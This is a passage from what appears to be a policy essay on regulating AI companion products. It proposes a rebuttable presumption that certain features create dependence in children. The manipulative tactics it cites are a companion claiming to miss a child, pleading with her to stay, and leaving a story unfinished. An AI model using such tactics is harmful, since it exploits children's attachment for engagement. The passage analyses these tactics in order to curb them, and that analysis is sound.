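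Parliament and the Council could go further and presume that certain features, such as claiming to miss a child or pleading with her to stay, are likely to create dependence. A provider could rebut the presumption with good evidence from real use. This would partly meet the Future of Life Institute's call for clearly defined and enforceable protections, and it would give companies a reason to do the long-term research that regulators lack. The general rule would still cover features outside the presumption, such as the unfinished story about the cave.
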